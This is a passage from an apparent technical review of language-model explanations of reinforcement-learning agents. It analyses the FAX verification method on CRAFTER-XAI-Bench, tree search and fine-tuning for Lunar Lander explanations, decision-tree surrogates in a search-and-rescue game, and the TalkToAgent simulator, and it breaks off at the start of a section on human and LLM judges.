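Retraining also changed the difficulty of the test. The raw output of the explanation tools, which no language model had written, scored 0.10 higher after the removal, so changes of this size can occur for reasons unrelated to an explainer's prior knowledge. The evaluator also has prior knowledge and may use it to fill gaps in an explanation when it derives the tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes a classifier in other ways and treat the result as a diagnostic, which seems right.

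The test still suits the original worry better than a disguise does, because it makes common knowledge differ from what the classifier learned. If an explainer without access to the model did well before the change and poorly after it, some of its earlier success must have come from agreement between what people expect and what the classifier had learned. The test can't identify which individual explanations were guesses. It can also miss a false belief when another feature stands in for the missing one. For example, if age takes over part of the role of prior crimes, an explanation based on a stereotype of repeat offenders may still predict the classifier's output well.

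Researchers could do something similar with a lander by training a network on seven of the eight state numbers, leaving out the tilt, and then giving the explainer all eight. The network might land less well, and it could still react to rotation, but it could not respond to the tilt directly. The prompt would have to include a feature attribution that assigns nothing to the tilt, because otherwise the explainer could not tell that this lander is unusual. If the explainer still wrote that the agent fired the left engine because the craft was leaning, it would be relying on prior knowledge of how a good lander behaves instead of the data in the prompt.

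## Testing explanations against the agent's behaviour in Crafter

Kim and colleagues' main test, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses agents that play the survival game Crafter with unusual goals. They chose these agents because a diabetes classifier is a poor test of whether an explainer knows a particular model, since the explainer can predict much of what the classifier does from medical common sense. A language model turns each explanation into predictions about how the agent will act in altered situations, and the researchers run the agent in those situations to check the predictions.

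### The game and the three agents

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 × 64 cells, far more than the agent's local map shows. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and survive zombies and skeletons, and it can gather materials to make tools. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark in which language models play games themselves, counts seven levels in this sequence of tools and achievements.

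Crafter has 17 actions: four moves, sleeping, doing nothing, placing four kinds of object, making six tools, and one called "do". *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes "do" as covering gathering, eating, drinking and fighting. Chopping a tree and hitting a zombie are therefore the same action, and which one happens depends on what is in front of the agent.

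Hafner's standard reward gives a point for each of 22 achievements, including defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton. Kim and colleagues' three agents, "diamond", "hoarder" and "pacifist", have other rewards, which their names reflect. The pacifist agent loses reward for attacking monsters.

The agents' names refer to what the researchers rewarded, which may differ from what the agents learned. None of Hafner's agents learned to collect iron or diamonds within a million training steps, including Rainbow, an extended version of the deep Q-networks used here. Experienced human players found a diamond in only 12% of their games. The "diamond" agent has a different reward and receives named features instead of an image, so it may do better, but it could still have habits that don't help it find diamonds. Researchers can find such habits by running the agent, but not by comparing an explanation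 with the intended goal.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each combining a question, an agent and a saved state of the game.

| Type | Questions (number of scenarios) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What is its immediate plan? (6) What is its future plan? (4) | 10 |
| Why | Why does it collect wood? (3) Why does it make a pickaxe instead of a sword? (3) Why does it not run from monsters? (4) | 10 |
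| What if | Would it act differently with an empty inventory? (4) Would it change its plan if it knew where a diamond was? (3) Would it replace a lost wood pickaxe? (4) | 11 |
| Counterfactual | When does it attack a monster? (6) When will it sleep? (4) | 10 |

The scenarios use only 14 saved states, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number. One state of the hoarder appears in six scenarios.

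### From an explanation to five predictions

The explainer gets the question, a description of the state and the agent's action, and writes an answer. A second language model, the evaluator, reads the answer and derives five predictions from it. For each one it names a claim in the answer, an edit to the state that would test the claim, and the single action that the agent should take after the edit if the claim is true. The researchers make the edit, run the policy on the edited state and compare. Let s′ₖ be the k-th edited state, aₖ the predicted action and π(s′ₖ) the action the policy takes. Then

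faithfulness score = (number of the five predictions for which π(s′ₖ) = aₖ) / 5

The evaluator's instructions include the sample claim that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high. To test it, the evaluator might lower the agent's health from 9 to 2 and predict that it will move left, away from the zombie. If the agent attacks anyway, the prediction fails and the claim rightly loses the point. But the prediction also fails if the agent moves up, even though fleeing upwards fits the explanation equally well.

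Any explanation that rules out an action without naming a replacement, such as "the pacifist won't attack the skeleton", has this problem. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) addresses a similar problem in open-ended writing, where a reader can't be expected to predict a model's exact words. The reader instead infers a set of possible outputs, and the explanation counts as precise if the actual output is in that set. A Crafter evaluator could likewise list every action an explanation allows. The lists would have to be short, since an explanation that allows 16 of the 17 actions is almost always right.

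Even a faithful explanation probably loses points because of this problem, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 54% of the explanation is false.

The test is also poorly suited to the questions about plans. An explainer may correctly write that the agent will gather wood, build a table and then make a pickaxe, but each prediction concerns only one action in one edited state. Running the policy for another 50 steps would test the sequence directly, with several runs to average out the game's randomness.

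### Fluent answers and failed predictions

Each score below is an average over 41 scenarios and three runs, for a total of 123 explanations and 615 predictions. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Explainer | Faithfulness, judged with Qwen3-32B | Faithfulness, judged with Qwen3-8B | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 | 506 |
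| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.17 | |
| Language model, free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5,958 |
| Language model, planned use of tools | 0.17 | 0.16 | 14,855 |
| The same, then asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | | |
| FAX: the same, with each claim tested on the agent | 0.46 | 0.28 | 38,663 |

Explanations produced without tools led to an average of 0.7 correct predictions out of five, while those from FAX, the method Kim and colleagues propose, led to 2.3. Yet every method that used a language model scored at least 0.96 for fluency. The planned tool user scored 0.99, slightly above FAX's 0.97, although 83% of the predictions made from its answers failed.

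The fluency grader is instructed to judge only the writing, so the two scores didn't have to agree. The gap matters because readers can't use the quality of the writing to spot a bad explanation. The informativeness score is more troubling. It estimates how confident a user would feel in predicting the agent, and the planned tool user and FAX both scored 0.90. By this estimate, a reader of the unchecked answers would feel well prepared to predict the agent but would be wrong about five times out of six.

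Access to tools alone helped little. The explainers could consult SHAP values and a summary of the episode, but Kim and colleagues argue that such tools can be unfaithful in a complex environment, and that a language model then turns their output into confident prose. The five lower scores lie within 0.06 of each other, so their order means little. FAX scored 0.46 in the main evaluation and 0.40 in another, and the researchers attribute the difference to the evaluator's choice of predictions.

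### How FAX checks a draft

FAX stands for Faithful Agentic XAI (explainable AI). The language model plans which tools to use, calls them and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests each with up to three tool calls before writing the final answer.

Only two tools are available for these tests. One edits the state and runs the policy on the result. The other searches for a similar state in which the policy acts differently, and accepts a candidate only after running the policy on it. Kim and colleagues call these tools "inherently faithful" because their results show what the policy actually did. A SHAP value is a calculation about the policy, and someone has to infer from it what the policy would do.

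The prompt instructs the language model to state before each test what should happen if the claim is true and what would count against it. After the test, the model marks the claim as supported, partially supported, falsified or inconclusive, and decides whether to keep, qualify or drop it.

Suppose an agent is standing at a table with wood and stone in its inventory, and there is iron three cells away. The agent makes a stone pickaxe, and according to the draft, it did so to mine the iron. This is plausible because mining iron takes a stone pickaxe. To check the explanation, FAX could replace the iron with grass and run the policy again.

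By Hafner's list of requirements, a stone pickaxe needs a nearby table, wood and stone, but no iron, so the agent can still make one after the edit. If the policy now walks away instead, the visible iron affected its decision and FAX can keep the claim. If it makes the pickaxe anyway, the decision did not depend on that iron, and FAX should drop the claim or reduce it to something it has observed, such as "the agent makes a stone pickaxe here whether or not it can see iron".

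A badly chosen edit could appear to support the claim. If FAX removed the stone from the inventory and the agent stopped trying to make the pickaxe, the result would fit the claim about iron, but it would also fit almost any other explanation for making the pickaxe. The action has no effect without stone, so any agent that had learned the recipe would stop. The prompt therefore requires edits that distinguish the claim from rival explanations.

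The iron test also doesn't settle a broader version of the claim, that the agent makes the pickaxe because iron usually turns up later. Removing the iron in view would not change what such an agent does. The test also can't distinguish a diamond seeker, which makes the pickaxe as a step towards iron, from a hoarder, which makes it as one more item. A better query for telling them apart would put a stone pickaxe in the inventory beforehand, because the diamond seeker has no use for a second one, while the hoarder might make it anyway. Kim and colleagues give an example in which two of their policies choose the same action in the same state and FAX explains them differently.

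However, a claim about the agent that holds in only 80% of the relevant states still passes three independent tests about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Kim and colleagues warn users not to take "verified" as a guarantee, since FAX tests claims only under particular edits.

### What produced the improvement

FAX does more work than the other methods, so Kim and colleagues tested whether any second look at the draft would have helped. They continued the same FAX runs with verification, with a prompt to reflect on the draft, or with the draft left unrevised. When prompted to reflect, the model called no tools in any of the 123 runs.

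Reflection did not improve the drafts' score, which was 0.18 both before and after it. With verification, the score was 0.40. FAX beat reflection in 34 scenarios, lost in 4 and tied in 3, with an average lead of 0.22 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats scenarios that share a state as independent, but 34 wins against 4 losses leave little doubt that FAX scores higher than reflection.

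Self-reflection may fail here because the draft explanation already reflects the language model's assumptions about the agent. If the model assumes that the agent is seeking iron, rereading the draft provides no evidence against this, but observing the agent make the pickaxe without iron does.

The comparison doesn't establish that checking each claim causes the improvement, because verification also gives the final writer many more observations of the agent. These might have helped even if they hadn't been chosen to test claims. A useful control would run the policy on the same number of randomly edited states and give the writer the results. If that did as well as FAX, the benefit would come from the extra data rather than from trying to refute the draft.

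More seriously, the evaluator may repeat FAX's own experiments. If the final answer reports that the agent still makes a stone pickaxe after the iron is gone, the evaluator can propose removing the iron and predict a stone pickaxe. If the policy always picks the action with the highest estimate, that prediction is certain to be correct. Kim and colleagues corrected for such copying in their tabular tests but describe no correction in Crafter.

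We can calculate how much copying it would take to account for FAX's whole lead. Let x be the share of predictions that repeat a reported experiment and always succeed, and suppose that the rest do no better than those from an unverified draft, at 0.18. Then

x + 0.18 × (1 − x) = 0.46, so x = 0.28 / 0.82 ≈ 0.34

If about a third of the predictions, or 1.7 out of every five, were copied from experiments FAX had already run, its explanations would be no better than the drafts at predicting anything it had not tried. With the lower score of 0.40, that share would be 27%. FAX's explanations would still be more faithful than the drafts, because a reported experiment is a true statement about the agent. But someone who wants to predict the agent's future behaviour needs more than a list of past experiments. Readers should be able to count the copies using the released explanations and scores.

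### How good is 0.46?

Kim and colleagues do not give a chance level. With 17 actions, uniform guessing would be right about 6% of the time (1/17 ≈ 0.059). This estimate is probably low, because an agent spends much of its time moving and interacting with what is in front of it. If the policy used only six actions, all equally often, an evaluator that guessed among those six would score 0.17. Every method except FAX scored about the same, so the other methods' explanations may have conveyed almost nothing about the particular agent.

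Another baseline is to guess that the agent will keep its original action. If the policy did so in half of the edited states, an evaluator that always predicted "no change" would score 0.50, higher than FAX. The true share may be much smaller, since the evaluator is supposed to choose edits that matter. Anyone with the released policies could measure it. Random answers passed 51% of Gross and Spieker's exact tests, so a score of 0.46 in Crafter could reflect more knowledge than a score of 0.51 on those tests.

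Adjusting for chance also allows a rough comparison with Kim and colleagues' tests on the original tabular classifiers, where guessing scores 0.5. The language model without tools covered 48% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on the tables, and 9% in Crafter if chance is 1/17. FAX covered 40% on the tables and 43% in Crafter. If chance in Crafter is 0.17, the model without tools did no better than guessing and FAX covered about 35%. Prior knowledge therefore appears to help far less in Crafter, while testing claims on the agent remains about as useful. However, the two tests score predictions differently, and Crafter combines a larger environment with unusual goals. Training a fourth agent on Hafner's standard reward and explaining it the same way would help separate these causes. If the model without tools did well on that agent, the unusual goals would be the main reason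 for its low score.

### Different tests for different explanations

Here the evaluator derives the tests from the explanation, as in the precision measure of Chen and colleagues. Given the explanation "the agent gathers resources when it can", an evaluator could put a tree directly in front of the agent and predict the action "do". All three agents would probably pass, so the explanation would score a point without distinguishing them. A more specific claim about when the hoarder stops gathering wood would be more useful, but also more likely to fail.

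Vagueness can also lower the score. Unlike Chen and colleagues' readers, the Crafter evaluator can't skip a case when the explanation implies nothing about it. It must always make five predictions, so it has to guess when an explanation says too little. Kim and colleagues think this partly explains the dashboard's low score. Still, the dashboard's 0.20 is second only to FAX's score, which suggests that the other methods' fluent explanations helped the evaluator no more than the dashboard's raw tool output did.

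Both problems would disappear if the test fixed a set of edited states in advance for each scenario and, as Mayne and colleagues did, collected predictions with and without the explanation. The policy would have to run only once per state. FAX would have to avoid querying those states, since otherwise its answers could contain the results.

### The evaluator's share in the score

Qwen3-32B, an open model released in 2025, wrote all the explanations that needed a language model and also derived the predictions. Using one model for both jobs could favour explanations in its own style. This bias is less of a risk when measuring faithfulness than fluency, because the predictions are checked against what the policy does. However, the model may make the same mistakes about Crafter in both jobs, and a model with better knowledge of the game might derive quite different predictions from the same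 explanations.

When Kim and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, although the explanations were no less true. FAX still ranked first, but the two evaluators agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement). Both evaluators belong to the same model family, so this comparison is little guide to how an unrelated evaluator would score the explanations. A much stronger evaluator might raise all the scores, or it might widen FAX's lead by making better use of precise claims.

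No people took part at any stage. The informativeness grader was instructed to take a human user's perspective, but this is not evidence that people would understand the explanations or predict the agent better after reading them.

### What verification costs and requires

FAX uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same procedure without verification and about 500 for a single prompt. The largest single call contains only about 6,100 tokens, so much of the total comes from resending the growing conversation to the language model at every step. That much computation may be reasonable for investigating why a robot hit a wall but excessive for commenting on every move in a game of up to 10,000 steps.

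Access to the agent limits the use of FAX more than cost does. FAX needs a policy that it can run on states that never occurred, and a tool that makes only sensible edits. Kim and colleagues note that experts must define the tools and the limits on valid states for each new domain. The exact tests of Gross and Spieker demand more, because they need a formal model of every state and transition, which is feasible for a 4 × 4 frozen lake but not for Crafter's random worlds.

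The query is simple for our lander. We change the tilt from −0.10 to 0, leave the other seven numbers alone and run the network to see if the left engine still fires. An agent that takes an image of the game as input, as Hafner's agents do, would need a redrawn image for every edit. An agent with a memory of earlier steps would also need a past consistent with the edit, because its memory might still contain the iron that we removed from view. If we have only a recording of an agent's flights, we can't run these tests. A claim about what it would have done with less tilt then remains a conjecture unless the recording contains a nearly identical state.

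## What search, training and summaries of the policy add to a prompt

Besides running the agent on edited states, researchers have given the explainer more attempts, practice on similar cases, a readable summary of the policy, or a simulator. These additions help diagnose what a prompt-only explanation lacks. If explanations improve when the language model gets more chances to think about the same text, the text already contained the necessary information, but if they improve only when the prompt includes more facts about the policy, better reasoning would not have been enough.

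### Searching for a better draft

In the study where they graded explanations in CartPole and Lunar Lander, Belouadah and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which use it to explore a tree of possible moves. Here each node of the tree is an explanation, and its children are revisions of it.

The search starts from the answer to the ordinary prompt. In each round, the program picks a node and has the language model score that explanation, criticise it, revise it and score the revision. The score is the sum of soundness, fidelity and, if the answer is correct, fluency, each from 0 to 2. A node can collect several scores r₁, r₂ and so on, because the program scores it again when it returns to it. Its quality is

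Q = (mean of the scores + lowest score) / 2

An explanation with scores of 6 and 3 has a Q of (4.5 + 3) / 2 = 3.75. One with scores of 4 and 4 has a Q of 4, so the formula prefers a steady explanation to one that the model rated highly once and poorly the next time. To choose the next node, the program computes

UCT(n) = Q(n) + c × √(log N / (nᵥ + ε))

where nᵥ is the number of visits to the node, N the number of visits to its parent, c a constant that sets how much the search favours neglected nodes, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose c is 1, the parent has three visits, the steady explanation has two and the erratic one has one. Their values are 4 + √(1.10/2) = 4.74 and 3.75 + √1.10 = 4.80, so the program works on the erratic one next, despite its lower quality.

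After four rounds, the program returns the explanation with the highest Q. According to the paper, this takes 16 language model calls per state instead of one. The table gives the average soundness in Lunar Lander, including the results of training, which are discussed below.

| Language model | One prompt | Search | Training | Training, then search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | | |
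| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | | |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | | |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 | 1.45 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.48 |

For the stronger models, search also removed most of the difference in scores between the environments. With search, GPT-4o scored 1.90 in CartPole, and its gap between CartPole and Lunar Lander shrank from 0.73 to 0.06. Claude's gap shrank from 0.30 to zero. LLaMA 70B still scored 0.50 lower in Lunar Lander.

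The search adds no facts about the agent. The critic receives the state, the mechanics and the warning about common mistakes, all of which were in the original prompt. GPT-4o therefore had most of what it needed to explain the lander soundly, but didn't use it in its first drafts.

But some of the gain may come from selecting for what the experts reward, because the search scores drafts using instructions that closely match the experts' rubric. Testing a single prompt that includes the rubric would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the grading criteria.

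GPT-4o's fidelity rose from 1.02 to 1.69, a smaller gain than in its soundness. The prompts may be the reason. The evaluator, the model that scores the drafts, is supposed to check whether an explanation names the two features with the largest positive credit, but its printed prompt has places only for the state, the mechanics and the common mistakes, not for the feature attribution. Unless the attribution was included with the state, the evaluator had to guess which features those were.

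### Who writes, who criticises and who chooses

The runs above used one language model for every job. Belouadah and colleagues then kept that model as the writer and used DeepSeek R1, the stronger model, for the other jobs. These are again soundness scores in Lunar Lander.

| Writer | Does every job itself | R1 as evaluator | R1 as critic | R1 as both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
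| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 1.22 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 2.00 |

A better evaluator helped all three writers. A better critic helped LLaMA 8B but barely helped the other two, presumably because good advice makes no difference if a weak evaluator then selects the wrong version.

The evaluator's results are close to what one would expect from picking the best of several independent explanations. Four rounds produce five explanations, counting the first. LLaMA 70B's average of 0.72 with one prompt means that at most 36% of its explanations were fully sound. If it wrote five independent explanations at that rate, the probability that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.64⁵ = 0.89, and a judge who always found it would raise the average to about 1.79. The measured average was 1.90. The same calculation gives 1.49 for LLaMA 8B, which scored 1.45, and 1.95 for GPT-4o, which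 scored 2.00.

So the weaker models could often write a sound explanation but could not recognise it. The critiques and the tree may have added little. But if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, five fresh drafts would not be independent, and the critiques did help by breaking that repetition. Having R1 choose among five drafts written without critiques would show whether the critiques and the tree helped, with less than half as many calls.

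LLaMA 8B's perfect score with R1 in both jobs is less impressive than it looks, because R1's critique can contain the correct explanation. For example, it may point out that the draft reverses the left engine's effect on the tilt, and LLaMA then only has to copy the correction. R1 scored 1.93 on its own with one prompt, so anyone able to call it eight times per state to improve LLaMA's answer could instead have asked R1 for the explanation once.

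Self-criticism greatly raised GPT-4o's soundness, but in Crafter, prompting the explainer to reflect on its draft left the faithfulness score at 0.18. In the first task, a draft that gets the left engine's effect wrong contradicts the prompt, so rereading the prompt can expose the error. Rereading seldom exposes a wrong claim about a Crafter agent's reasons.

### Learning from example explanations

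For the training experiment, o1-preview wrote explanations of 500 decisions in each environment. The researchers checked them by hand and used 400 to train three of the weaker models and 100 for validation. The training inputs contain only the state, the action and the feature attribution, with no description of the engines, so the model has to learn the mechanics from the examples. Training LLaMA 8B took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and the trained model needs only one call per explanation.

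Training raised LLaMA 8B's soundness in Lunar Lander from 0.48 to 1.90 and its fidelity from 0.48 to 1.81, putting it ahead of the trained LLaMA 70B and GPT-4o. All three trained models got full marks in CartPole. The Lunar Lander ranking probably reflects the training settings more than any advantage of small models. LLaMA 8B went through the examples ten times, LLaMA 70B eight times and GPT-4o six times, and the researchers trained LLaMA 70B in a compressed form to fit it into memory.

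LLaMA 8B may have come to understand the lander, or it may have learned which sentences go with which numbers. A good explanation for firing a side engine depends largely on the signs of four numbers: horizontal position, horizontal speed, tilt and angular velocity. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs. The examples are balanced across the four actions, with about 100 for each, or roughly six per combination if the combinations are equally common. A model could get nearly full marks by learning a stock explanation for each combination and inserting the features with the highest credit.

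The trained LLaMA models did worse with the search procedure. LLaMA 8B fell from 1.90 to 1.48 in Lunar Lander and from 2.00 to 1.84 in CartPole. Belouadah and colleagues suggest that it had learned a direct mapping from state and attribution to explanation, and that prompts unlike those in training interfered with that mapping. This is consistent with the model giving stock explanations, since a model that understood the engines should be able to use a critique. But narrow training can also weaken a model's ability to follow other instructions, even if what it learned about landers is sound.

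The 15 test states can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they came from the same simulator and agent as the examples. Belouadah and colleagues make no claim about states unlike those in the training set, and they did not test a model trained on one environment in the other. One test would be to swap the effects of the two side engines, describe the change in the prompt and see whether the trained model still gives the old reasons. Another would be to ask it to explain the actions of a badly trained agent. The 400 training examples explain how each action helps a competent agent to land, so the model would probably give a benefit for a mistake too.

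The examples also contain 400 of this agent's decisions, and a model could in principle learn the agent's habits from them. But each example states which action the agent took, so the model can imitate the explanation without learning to predict what the agent will do.

*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) removes this shortcut by leaving the action to be explained out of the prompt. In a control task, the explainer gets only the preceding states, actions and rewards, and has to write an explanation that reflects the agent's next decision. Our lander's explainer would get the drift and the lean, but not the fact that the left engine fired. The explainer is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards generated by a rectified flow, a kind of model that learns to turn random noise into realistic outputs. Each policy has its own explainer, trained with its own rewards.

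This training gives an explainer a stronger incentive to learn an unusual agent's habits than imitating o1-preview does. How faithful its explanations become depends on what the rewards measure. They are probabilistic to reflect disagreement among people about how good an explanation is. If the rewards mostly capture people's opinions, the training could favour convincing explanations over true ones.

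### Putting a summary of the policy in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt without modifying the language model. They used a decision tree trained to imitate the policy as a surrogate model, which supplies the list of yes-or-no answers that led to the action in the current state. The prompt contains a description of the search-and-rescue game, a note on what the list means, three worked examples, and finally the list and the action. One of the examples shows how to infer a strategy from a list. Eleven features in that example's list concern rubble and only one concerns whether a room has been explored, so the expert who wrote the explanation concludes that the engineer is mainly looking for rubble.

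An expert graded GPT-4's explanations by hand. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the agent's strategy correctly. Each figure for the rescue and search agents covers 20 explanations. "Long-term" means the agent needs more than one further step to reach its goal. "Ambiguous" means both strategies would lead to the same action now but different actions in the next step.

| Agent and situation | Decision path | State with samples of the agent's behaviour | State only |
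|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rescue, short-term | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Search, long-term | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Search, short-term | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Search, ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed route | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In the ambiguous states, GPT-4 averaged 0.35 across the two agents from the state alone and 0.90 with the path. An explainer given only the state and the action can't average more than about 0.50 there, so the path must have supplied information about the policy that the state lacked.

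The comparison is less well controlled for the fixed-route agent. In the search-and-rescue prompts, only the version with the path warns that the agent may not be making optimal decisions. GPT-4 may have needed that warning as much as the path to conclude that the agent was ignoring rubble and victims. Adding the warning to all three prompts would easily remove this difference. The prompts also differ in format, with the path written as sentences and the full state as rows of ones and zeros.

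### Where the path did worse

The path replaces the description of the state, so the explainer loses any information the tree did not use. When the search agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 named the specific goal in 70% of cases with the path, compared with 90% with the state alone and 95% with samples. When the goal was further away, GPT-4 named the right kind of goal in 75% of cases with the path but the right room in only 25%. An explanation such as "the engineer is looking for an unexplored room" is faithful but leaves out where the engineer is going.

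The researchers also asked GPT-4 to use its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. For the rescue agent in short-term situations, it was right 40% of the time with the path, 75% with samples and 65% with the state alone. Zhang and colleagues say accuracy was lowest with the path because the path covers only the current decision. If the engineer is about to reach the rubble, the path contains the reason for this step but not what the engineer needs to consider afterwards. They suggest putting the state back into the prompt alongside the path.

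GPT-4 generally invented less when the prompt included the path. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with the same accuracy results, reports how often an explanation contained made-up facts or reasoning. Over the seven situations in the table above, the rate averages about 9% with the path and 32% with the state alone. For the fixed-route agent, it was 5% with the path, 30% with the state alone and 57% with samples of the agent's behaviour. According to the researchers, GPT-4 invented less with the state alone than with the samples because it tended to be cautious when it had little information.

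### When the summary is wrong

A decision tree is itself an explanation of the policy, so it too can be unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes and counted how often the tree's action matched the original policy's. The actions matched every time for the fixed-route agents, 83% of the time for the searching engineer and 78% for an agent in Pacman. The figure was 75% for an agent in BabyAI, a small world in which an agent walks to a named object. All of these agents followed hand-written rules, and a tree might imitate a trained network less accurately.

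The system explains an action only if the tree chose it too, to avoid describing the wrong decision. In Pacman this leaves more than a fifth of the agent's decisions unexplained. Even when the tree and the network choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons. Suppose a lander's network fires the left engine because of the tilt, but in the recorded flights the craft usually leans right when it drifts right. The tree may then learn to test only the drift. In our lander's state, both would fire the left engine, and the language model would accurately report the tree's reason, which is not the one the network used.

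Longer paths also include conditions that a person who wrote the policy would hardly count among its reasons. One of the worked examples lists 32 conditions for a single move east, and 13 of them name rooms that the engineer is not in. Those 13 result from the way the tree narrows down the engineer's position. The lander would be harder still to explain with a tree. The landing routine in the simulator's source code compares a weighted sum of position, speed, tilt and angular velocity with a threshold. The usual kind of decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it would need many tests such as "is the speed above 0.12?" to approximate a rule that fits on one line.

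In Pacman, where the tree was also less accurate, GPT-4's results were mixed. GPT-4o ranked the explanations by comparing them with ones generated from the hand-written rules. It ranked explanations from the state alone first for correctness in 40% of cases and those with the path first in 32%, but explanations with the path did better on informativeness. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work better for high-level explanations, such as why a robot went to the kitchen, than for explaining a series of velocity commands. The method also needs structured inputs instead of images.

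### Simulating the alternatives

None of the summaries so far includes what the action will lead to. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the explainer access to a simulator. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks and has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. Each pump feeds more than one tank, so raising one level can disturb the other, and a level sometimes moves the wrong way before it moves the right way. The agent may therefore choose a pump voltage for its effect several minutes later.

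TalkToAgent consists of five copies of GPT-4.1 with different instructions. The coordinator reads the user's question and picks a tool. The coder writes any program the tool requires, the evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and the debugger suggests corrections if it fails. The explainer then describes the resulting charts.

One tool computes SHAP values for the current state. In one example, they indicate that the error in the second tank's level mainly drives the first pump, and the error in the first tank's level the second pump. A second tool simulates the future and splits the expected reward by time and by purpose:

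Q(s, a) = expected sum over components k and steps t of γᵗ × rₜ,ₖ

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In this task the components are the errors in the two lower tanks and a small penalty for abrupt changes in voltage. For example, with scaled errors of 0.10 and 0.05 and a change of 0.20 in one voltage, the reward is −(100 × 0.10² + 100 × 0.05² + 0.20²) = −1.29. The tool would report this reward as −1.00 for the first tank, −0.25 for the second and −0.04 for the change in voltage. An explainer can then see that the agent accepts an error in one tank now and reduces both later.

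The third tool answers "what if" questions by changing the agent's actions for a time and simulating the result. A user can ask for a specific voltage, for a different style of control, or for another controller altogether, which the coder then writes. If the user asks for more conservative behaviour, each new voltage moves only part of the way towards the one the agent chose:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

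If the agent jumps from 2 to 4 volts and α is 0.3, the conservative version goes to 2.6 and then 3.02. In another example, the user asks for the opposite of what the agent did, to stop the first tank's level from moving the wrong way. In simulation, this helps the first tank but makes the same problem worse in the second. A prompt-only explainer could have suggested such a trade-off but not measured it.

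In a test with 90 questions, the coordinator picked the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time when its prompt included examples, and 96.6% without them. With GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model tested, the figure without examples was 85.0%. The debugger also reduced the number of failed programs. These results measure how well the system finds and runs a tool, while Kim and colleagues assess the explanations themselves only by discussing examples. Better tool use may not lead to better explanations, since in Crafter, explainers that could use tools freely did hardly better than one without any.

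A simulator shows what the pumps will do to the tanks, but the agent may have learned to act on something else. Simulating the CartPole agent that pushes left at the edge of the screen would show that the push ends the episode, but not why the agent pushed. In the Crafter tests, researchers changed the state and watched what the agent did, which shows what it responds to. Most of TalkToAgent's alternatives instead change the action and show what happens to the tanks. They can support the claim that an action was good, but the claim that the agent took it for that reason needs a test that changes the state.

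The training settings can at least rule out some reasons for an action. The tank agent acts every 20 seconds and has a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward 44 steps (about 15 minutes) ahead counts for 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, of an immediate one. An explanation that the agent is preparing for something more than 15 minutes away is therefore probably wrong, even if the simulation confirms the benefit.

### Weak reasoning or missing information

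Most of GPT-4o's failures in Lunar Lander came from poor reasoning, since more attempts at the same material nearly eliminated them. o1-preview got full marks with a single prompt, so models that reason at length before they answer have largely made the search unnecessary. The weakest models also lacked practice with the lander's rules, which 400 examples gave them.

The search agent's ambiguous states are the clearest case of missing information. A current model that saw only the state and the action would face the same limit as GPT-4.

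The fixed-route agent falls in between. GPT-4 could often predict the agent's next move from samples of its behaviour, so the prompt contained evidence of an unusual policy. But GPT-4 named the strategy in only 5% of cases. A model that reasons better, or GPT-4 with a warning that the agent might not be sensible, could plausibly have done much better without a decision tree.

No study has separately varied the explaining model's reasoning ability and the information in its prompt on the same decisions. One could do this by having GPT-4 and a current reasoning model explain the actions of Zhang and colleagues' agents, giving each model the state alone, the state with samples of the agent's behaviour, or the state with the path through the tree. If the reasoning model did as well with samples as with the path, recordings of an agent's behaviour would often be enough, and the tree, which introduces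 its own errors, would be unnecessary. If it still did better with the path, explaining models would need access to the policy even in a game with 20 rooms.

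## Whether people and automatic judges notice wrong explanations

A wrong explanation does less harm if the reader can see that it is wrong. Most readers can't run the agent on edited states, so they judge an explanation by how it sounds and by what they have seen the agent do. Researchers with hundreds of explanations to grade have a similar problem, and many now use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade them instead of a person.

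### What people predicted and what they preferred

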